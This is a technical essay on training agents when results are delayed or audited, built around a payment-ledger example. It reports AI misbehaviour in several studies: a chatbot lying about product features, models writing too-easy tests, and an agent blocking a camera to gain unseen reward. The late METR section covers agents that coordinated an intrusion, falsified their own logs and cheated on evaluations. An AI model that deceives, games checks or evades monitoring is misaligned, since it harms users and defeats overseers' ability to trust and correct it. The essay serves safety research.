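The simplest remedy is to cap the product. With a cap of 2 in the 60% case, 1,000 old episodes are worth more than 300 fresh ones, rather than 20. But the average weight falls from 1 to 0.43, and all of the lost weight comes from the episodes most typical of the new policy. The estimate is steadier, but it is an estimate of something between the old policy's results and the new one's.

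Another remedy is to weight each step only by its own ratio $w_t$, as PPO and GRPO do at the level of tokens. In the 60% case, no weight then exceeds 1.2. But these weights don't account for how the new policy would have behaved later in the episode. When the agent ran the check half the time, opening the outdated ledger cut the chance of success by 0.5 compared with opening the current one. Now that it runs the check 90% of the time, the difference is only 0.1. The old verdicts still reflect the old difference, so the update against the outdated ledger is five times too large.

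A per-step ratio also ignores how the policy has changed at earlier steps. If the new policy opened the outdated ledger 1% of the time instead of 20%, the steps after opening it would count twenty times too much. Overcounting them can hurt other behaviour that depends on the same weights.

PPO's clip adds a bias of its own. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the limits on the ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the credit is +0.1 for a success and −0.9 for a failure. Running the check has a ratio of 1.8, above the upper limit, so its positive credit has no effect. Skipping it has a ratio of 0.2, below the lower limit, so the penalty for the failed payment has no effect. The only remaining updates come from payments that succeeded without a check because the agent had opened the current ledger, and these make skipping more likely. The average update to the shared weight is −0.007 instead of +0.018.

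The clip is useful for fresh episodes because it stops a single batch from changing the policy too much. With episodes that are eight weeks old, it pulls the agent back towards its policy from eight weeks ago. *Batch Size-Invariance for Policy Optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) uses the clip to limit the distance from a recent policy, and a separate ratio to correct for the policy that acted. A bootstrapped critic, like ArCHer's, avoids the long product by learning from one step at a time, though it can still be inaccurate.

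### Matching verdicts to episodes

Before making any of these corrections, the trainer has to know which episode a verdict belongs to. The problem arises even with delays of a few seconds. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) simulated a person who watches an agent in a maze or a taxi game and approves or disapproves of individual moves. The feedback came at once 30% of the time, one move late 60% of the time and two moves late 10% of the time. An agent that credits its latest move would be wrong 70% of the time, and Arakawa and colleagues found that ignoring the delay could make human feedback do more harm than good. Their method, which applies each piece of feedback to several recent moves, worked even though the trainer wrongly assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

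A company can avoid this guesswork by putting an episode number on each payment order. The number doesn't help when one result reflects many episodes, such as when a supplier writes at the end of the month that two of twenty payments are missing but doesn't say which. The trainer then has one equation for twenty unknown verdicts. Least squares can still estimate how much each kind of action contributes on average, but only if the mix of actions varies from month to month. Efroni and colleagues use least squares in the same way for the steps of an episode.

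Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues studied a harder version in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2018). In a *bandit* problem, each round is a single choice that doesn't affect later rounds. Here the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, not which choices produced them. The solution is to repeat the same choice in long blocks, so that most of the rewards arriving during a block come from that choice. If the average delay is 30 rounds, about 30 rewards are pending at any time, so a block of 300 rounds has about 10% of its rewards wrongly assigned, and a block of 3,000 has about 1%. Pike-Burke and colleagues prove that, with this method, if the learner knows the average delay, the delay adds a fixed amount to its total loss instead of multiplying it.

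For an agent, the equivalent would be to run one version of the policy for several months and then another. This could show which version does better, but not which of its steps made the difference.

Verdicts that haven't arrived yet cause a different error. Suppose suppliers complain only when a payment is missing, and half the complaints take more than a month. A trainer who counts silence as success after a month will see a failure rate of 5% when the true rate is 10%. Dividing the observed rate by the share of complaints that usually arrive within a month gives the true rate, but only if the delay is the same for every kind of failure. If suppliers take longest to notice payments to an old account, the outdated ledger will look safer than it is.

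### Predicting the verdict from early signals

Economists often want to know the effect of a policy decades before all the results are in. Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* for this in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). From older cases in which the final outcome $R$ is known, the researcher learns to predict it from several early signals $S$. The prediction then stands in for the outcome in new cases:

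$$\hat R=\mathbb E[R\mid S].$$

The key assumption is that the action affects the outcome only through these signals, so once $S$ is known, the action gives no further information about $R$. The relation between signals and outcome must also be the same in old and new cases. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment rates from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the nine-year results.

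In the payment example, suppose the early signal is whether the agent ran the check. Old payments succeeded 100% of the time with it and 80% without it, so the index is 1 or 0.8. The agent runs the check half the time whichever ledger it chose, so the index averages 0.9 for both ledgers and the choice between them gets no credit. The assumption fails because the ledger affects the payment in a way this signal doesn't capture. Adding the ledger's age to the signals would fix the problem, but the trainer would have to know that it matters.

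Training can also make the second assumption false. If the index rewards running the check, the agent may learn to run it and ignore the result. Checking would then no longer predict success as it did before, and the trainer wouldn't find out until the real verdicts arrived.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) combines early signals with final results as they come in. The task was to find podcasts that listeners would keep returning to over two months. The method starts with a forecast for each show and revises it as listening data arrive, and its uncertainty about a show determines how much more to recommend it. It did better than either waiting two months for full results or optimising a short-term measure. Because final results keep arriving, they eventually correct a bad forecast. But the method needs a large history of similar shows to learn how early listening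 relates to later listening. Each recommendation is also a single choice instead of a chain of steps.

### Showing evaluators simulated consequences

An evaluator who judges an agent's work immediately is predicting how it will turn out, and the agent may be able to influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

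Training the chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised customer satisfaction, while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three options had it. The trained chatbot claimed that two of them did, and the customer was pleased until the television arrived without it.

In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome. Liang and colleagues express the difference with two averages. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and $U(s,z)$ the expected value of what the customer then does if the true state of the world is $s$:

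$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad \text{hindsight}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

In the first average, $s$ comes from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot can distort. In the second, it comes from a simulator's beliefs $P$, and the trainer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot still affects what the customer buys, but no longer gains by making the product sound better than it is. This holds even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

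Liang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on shopping, restaurant recommendations, and course advising, using 10,000 comparisons for each task. Training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true value, and the gain also appeared in a study with human users. A model trained with hindsight only on shopping did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while training on immediate ratings made the model do worse than before training.

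The main weakness is the simulator. In these experiments, a larger language model played both the customer and the world during training, and a table listed each product's features. The consequences of a tax return are much harder to simulate. The argument about honesty also applies to a chatbot that only talks, but an agent that files returns or sends payments changes the world. The simulator therefore has to account for the agent's actions, and the agent can learn to choose actions whose results the simulator overrates. RLHS also gives one rating to the whole conversation, so the trainer still needs another method to divide it among the steps.

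### Approval in place of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives up on later results altogether. After each step, an overseer rates how good the action looks, taking its likely long-term effects into account. The trainer uses that rating as the only credit for the step:

$$c_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad c_t=\text{approval}(s_t,a_t).$$

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer looks ahead, but training never rewards a step for what happened afterwards. This is stricter than discounting, which only shrinks the influence of later rewards.

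MONA is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that exploit the reward. In one of the paper's three experiments, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its reward depends on passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the overseer judges the tests before any program exists, so the model gains nothing from making its later work easier. In another experiment, an agent in a small grid world learned under ordinary training to block a camera so that it could collect extra reward unseen, and MONA prevented this too. Two of the three experiments had only two steps, so they provide little evidence about episodes with hundreds.

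An overseer who knew every value in the payment example could rate each step at its true advantage without waiting for the supplier. But an overseer who thinks the outdated ledger is fine will rate it at 0, and no number of missing payments will change the agent's choice. The agent also can't discover a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. The developers could retrain the overseer on late verdicts, but this would bring back some of the incentives that MONA removes, because the agent would again earn credit for whatever led to good results.

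The RLHS experiments suggest another limit of MONA, which relies on an overseer's foresight. The shopping chatbot in those experiments learned to exploit that kind of foresight with a single false claim. MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick several steps in advance, but an agent can still learn to make one step look better than it is.

### Training on real results

Forecasting is the easiest real-world task to train on when results are delayed. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market. The model read earlier news headlines and gave a probability for each event. It became about as accurate as o1, then a leading model, and was better calibrated. The events had already happened when training began, so the researchers didn't have to wait for results.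 The difficulty is keeping news of the results out of what the model reads.

A forecast also doesn't change the event, so we can score every possible forecast against one result. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 and one of 90% has an error of 0.01. Group-relative comparison therefore works even though the event occurs only once. A payment can't be scored this way, because the supplier's complaint relates only to the account the agent paid.

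*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the coding company Cursor trains a model on its users' reactions. The model suggests the next edit to a program, and the user accepts or ignores it almost at once. Releasing a new version and collecting enough reactions for the next update took one and a half to two hours, so the episodes were never old enough to need large corrections. Cursor reported that the model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. But a suggestion that a user accepts today can still cause a fault next month, which an immediate reaction can't reflect.

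The trainer didn't wait weeks in either case for a result that the agent had caused. Dwarkesh argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this is a serious gap. Building a business or winning a court case may take months or years, and a trainer can't repeat it thousands of times with different actions to isolate what worked. His essay is an opinion piece, but the methods that compare actions from the same state do depend on such repetitions.

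After discovering the Medicare break-in late, OpenAI took steps to get verdicts sooner. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and expanded its monitoring, according to IT-Online. An alarm now goes off during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, the company's chief strategy officer said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. Such an alarm works for break-ins because the evidence is in the commands the agent sends, but it would miss a payment made from an outdated ledger.

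## Human judges and audits as the source of the verdict

An outdated ledger doesn't trigger an error, so someone has to check the payment against the supplier's real bank details. That person will miss some incorrect payments, flag some correct ones, and have time to check only a fraction. The trainer then has to assign credit with no verdict on most payments and some wrong verdicts on the rest.

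### Verdicts with random errors

Suppose an auditor examines every payment, reports a failed one with probability $d$, the detection rate, and wrongly reports a successful one with probability $f$, the false-alarm rate. If $R$ is the true result and $\tilde R$ is the auditor's verdict, then

$$\mathbb E[\tilde R\mid R]=(1-d)+(d-f)\,R.$$

The first term is a constant, so it cancels when we compare two actions. If the errors depend only on the result and not on what the agent did, every average credit is multiplied by $d-f$. With a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the average credit for skipping the check falls from −0.1 to −0.045. The agent still learns to run the check, but the trainer needs about 41 episodes instead of 8 before the standard error of the update falls to the size of its gradient.

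The overall success rate doesn't show this. The auditor passes 90.5% of payments, close to the true 90%, because the false alarms nearly offset the missed failures. Yet nearly half of the reported failures are payments that arrived, so an investigator who searches those transcripts for the step that caused the failure has none to find.

A company can estimate the detection rate by having two auditors check the same payments. If each reports 50 failures, all real, and 25 are on both lists, each auditor found half of what the other found. This suggests a detection rate of 50% and about 100 failures in total. The estimated rate is too high if some failures are so subtle that both auditors tend to miss them.

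### Auditing one payment in ten

Suppose the auditor makes no mistakes but examines only a random tenth of the payments, and the trainer counts the rest as passes. The detection rate is 10%, so the average credit for skipping the check shrinks to −0.01. The reported success rate is 99%, and 90% of groups of ten contain no reported failure, compared with 35% when the auditor examines every payment.

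The trainer can instead ignore the unaudited payments and divide the credit for each audited one by $q$, its probability of being audited:

$$c=\frac{I}{q}\,(R-b),$$

where $I$ is 1 for an audited payment and 0 otherwise. Since $I$ averages to $q$, the average credit for skipping the check returns to −0.1. The price is noise. With a baseline of 0.9, the variance of the check's update rises from 0.02 to 0.2225, about eleven times as much. The trainer now needs 89 episodes, but only about nine audits, so each audit is worth nearly as much as before.

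Counting unaudited payments as passes is not much worse in this case. It takes 98 episodes if the baseline is the reported success rate of 99%, although the updates are ten times smaller and regularisation can more easily outweigh them. Serious problems start when the chance of an audit depends on what the agent did.

Auditors often have good reasons to examine some kinds of payment more than others. If they examine 30% of payments from the outdated ledger and 5% of the others, they still audit one payment in ten overall. The success rate among audited payments is only 70%, because the risky ones are overrepresented. Dividing each audited result by that payment's probability of being audited corrects this, and the variance drops to 0.106, less than half of what random audits give. But the correction requires a record of those probabilities, and it fails for any kind of payment that auditors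 never examine.

A monitor can help choose which episodes to audit. Naagarajan and Streif compared the internal activations of customer-service agents with those from episodes known to have succeeded. Their monitor ranked a random failure above a random success 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a simple count of steps. They recommend using such monitors to rank episodes for review, because when failures are rare, many flagged episodes will be successes.

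A model can also judge every payment while auditors correct it on a sample. If $\hat R$ is the model's prediction of the verdict, the credit becomes

$$c=\hat R-b+\frac{I}{q}\,(R-\hat R).$$

This is correct on average however bad the model is, as long as the trainer knows $q$. With random audits of one payment in ten, a perfect model would bring the variance back down to 0.02. A model based only on whether the agent ran the check would barely reduce it, from 0.2225 to 0.20.

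### When a harmless choice affects detection

Suppose the agent formats payment orders in one of two layouts, equally often. Auditors catch every failed payment in the first layout but only half of those in the second. The layout doesn't affect whether the supplier gets the money. But orders in the first layout pass 90% of the time and those in the second 95%, so the second layout earns an average credit of +0.025 and the first −0.025.

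Training then shifts the agent towards the second layout. The reported success rate rises from 92.5% to 95%, while the true rate stays at 90%. Missed failures also weaken the incentive to run the check by raising the average credit for skipping it from −0.075 to −0.05. All of this can happen without the agent intending it. More audits of the same kind won't help, because they would only measure the wrong difference more precisely.

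Weighting by audit probability corrects for any effect the layout has on which payments the auditors select, but not for any effect on what they notice in the payments they audit. To correct for the latter, the trainer needs a second source of verdicts that doesn't depend on the layout, such as the bank's record of who received the money, for at least a random sample of payments. Software could also convert every order to a standard form before an auditor reads it.

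### Paying to see the reward

Auditing takes resources, so how much to audit is also a decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that chooses both an action and whether to see the reward at a cost $c$. Rewards it doesn't see still count towards its total.

This cost makes close decisions much more expensive. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by $\Delta$ takes about $1/\Delta^2$ observations. A learner that sees every reward free of charge loses at most $\Delta$ on each, or about $1/\Delta$ in total, while one that has to pay loses about $c/\Delta^2$. Never finding out which action is better can cost $n\Delta$ over $n$ rounds. The worst case is roughly where the two losses are equal:

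$$\frac1\Delta=n\Delta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{loss}\approx n^{1/2},\qquad \frac{c}{\Delta^2}=n\Delta\;\Rightarrow\;\text{loss}\approx c^{1/3}n^{2/3}.$$

Krueger and colleagues give the same two growth rates. Over a million rounds, the learner's loss is on the order of 1,000 if it observes every reward without penalty, and 10,000 if each observation subtracts 1 from its total reward. In the second case, it observes about one reward in a hundred.

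When each round is a single independent choice, the best strategy is to pay for observations at first and then stop for good, because a learner that skips an observation learns nothing and has less time left to use what it learns later. This assumes that nothing changes, so a company that keeps retraining its agent has to keep auditing it.

Deciding when to stop observing rewards is difficult. One more observation seldom changes which action looks best, so a learner that values observations one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations it would take to change that. The learner makes those observations only if their total cost is less than a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. They also point out that observing rewards is useless in states that every policy passes through. In the payment example, the agent always submits the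 order, so judging the submission separately couldn't change what it does.

Their model assumes that rewards arrive immediately and that the learner can pay to see only the latest one. An auditor's verdict comes late, but the auditor can choose any past payment to examine.

### Missing rewards still count

A learner may also be unable to request a reward directly. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) separates the task from the process that reveals rewards, called the *monitor*. The task is a Markov decision process, the standard model with states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own states and determines what the learner sees. If the monitor never misreports, the learner sees either the true reward $r_t$ or $\bot$, meaning "unobservable".

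Their example is a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody complains, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been home, so the robot shouldn't treat silence as approval. In a small grid world, an agent that counted missing rewards as zero learned to ask for monitoring only where the reward was positive, and walked through penalty cells while unmonitored. The same can happen when a trainer counts unaudited payments as passes and the agent's behaviour affects which ones get audited.

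The agent can still learn the best policy if the monitor is truthful and every reward is observable at least some of the time, much as every kind of payment must have some chance of being audited. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) has the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe, which is the best strategy against the worst case. For example, if an option leads to either a snake or a treasure chest and the agent can never observe which, it assumes the snake.

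An agent may avoid monitoring because it carries a penalty, not because the agent is hiding something. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the best policy is to leave monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent doesn't see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) uses function approximation so that agents can generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones. A trainer who audits one payment in ten relies on the same kind of generalisation.

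### How reliable the judges are

People judge a decision partly by its result, even when the result was a matter of luck. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with the result of each. The students rated the same decision as better thought out when the result was good, although those asked whether results should matter said they shouldn't. Aiyer and colleagues found the effect again in a 2023 replication of the first experiment.

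Suppose a person scores each step of a payment after learning the verdict, and each score is halfway between the step's true advantage and the verdict minus 0.9.

| | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: check | Step 4: submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed payment, true advantage | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Failed payment, biased score | −0.65 | −0.45 | −0.7 | −0.45 |
| Rescued payment, true advantage | −0.4 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
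| Rescued payment, biased score | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.3 | +0.05 |

These scores still train the policy correctly on average, because both true advantages and verdicts minus a baseline do. But the bias brings back much of the noise that step scores were meant to remove. It does more harm to an investigator, who would see harmless formatting treated as a serious error. Asking for scores before revealing the verdict would avoid the bias, but the judge might then miss that the ledger was outdated. An auditor could instead record one score before learning the verdict and another after.

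People also adjust their feedback to what they have come to expect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier user studies in which trainers praised correct behaviour less often once the agent had settled into it. The paper therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it directly as the credit. The advantage shrinks in a similar way in the payment example. Running the check after opening the outdated ledger has an advantage of +0.5 if the agent runs it half the time, but only +0.1 if it runs it 90% of the time. Scores from last year therefore reflect how the agent behaved then. Treating the fading praise as a falling reward may cause the agent to unlearn the behaviour.

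Model judges are cheaper but can be much worse. Naagarajan and Streif used a 24-billion-parameter model to judge whether each of 660 customer-service episodes had succeeded, and it labeled 99% of them failures. Only 64 of the episodes had succeeded, so even if every episode it passed was one of them, $d-f$ would be about 0.1. The probabilities behind its answers were no better than chance at separating failures from successes. One reason is that a successful conversation can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. They also cite Advani (2026), in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies ranked a failure above a success more than 65% of the time.

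*AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025) compared twelve model judges with expert reviews of 1,302 web agent episodes. No model was the best judge on every set of tasks. Automatic rules also made errors, and tended to count fewer successes than the experts did.

Software tests can be wrong in either direction. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written contributions that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't interpret the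 result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

If an agent passes the tests 60% of the time, and half of the passing contributions and all of the failing ones are unacceptable, the tests catch 40 of every 70 unacceptable contributions, or 57%. But the errors aren't random. If an agent's choice affects only qualities that the tests don't measure, such as how easy the code is to read, that choice gets zero credit on average, however much maintainers care about those qualities.

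Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for other valid solutions. Training on such tests would reward the agent for guessing the original developer's approach.

### An audit of 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions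 of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. For six more they identified a likely author but not the action, and for one they found neither. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also identified the agent that set up the board and another that gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

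The choice of transcripts greatly affected what the investigators found. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and it later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A broader set, selected by whether an agent had used the board, led the investigators to discover that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

METR found falsified records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small, obvious test, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. The agents wanted to alter these records because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. Other activity was missing because the agents' working environments had been reset. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them, usually to within seconds but in a few places only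 to within hours.

The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

Knowing who wrote a message doesn't establish how much it mattered. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so the investigators couldn't query it to test what it would have done in other circumstances. Agents had also started another board about five hours before the main one, and they might have organised there if nobody had set up the main board. Setting it up may therefore not have been a cause under the but-for test. The evaluation also contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible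 to complete in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

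### What an audit has to record

An auditor's report can be accurate and still be useless for training if it leaves out how the auditor reached the verdict. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that feedback depends on the judge's knowledge and tiredness, the information on the screen and the current state of the agent. The table also includes what the corrections above require.

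| Record | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Episode number, version of the agent and probabilities of its actions | Matches the verdict to the steps and corrects for later changes in the policy |
| Probability that auditors would select the episode | Gives the weight of the verdict and keeps "not audited" separate from "passed" |
| What the auditor could see, and whether they knew the result | Helps to identify outcome bias and failures they had no means of noticing |
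| Second verdicts on a random sample | Estimates how often auditors miss failures or raise false alarms |
| The exact action blamed and the definition of responsibility | Prevents the trainer from mixing root causes with missed chances to recover |
| The replacement action and the results of any reruns | Turns blame into an amount of credit |
| Gaps in the logs and whether the agent could have altered them | Shows which steps lack a reliable record |

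Suppose an auditor examines a random tenth of payments and finds the one that used an outdated ledger and skipped the check. With only the verdict and the audit probability, the trainer can give each of the four steps a credit of $(0-0.9)/0.1=-9$. If the company can also restore the saved states in a test system and rerun the payment, the estimated advantages approach −0.4 for the ledger and −0.5 for the skipped check. Dividing by the audit probability makes these −4 and −5, and formatting and submitting get zero credit. The auditor has to examine successful payments in the same way, including those where the check caught an error.
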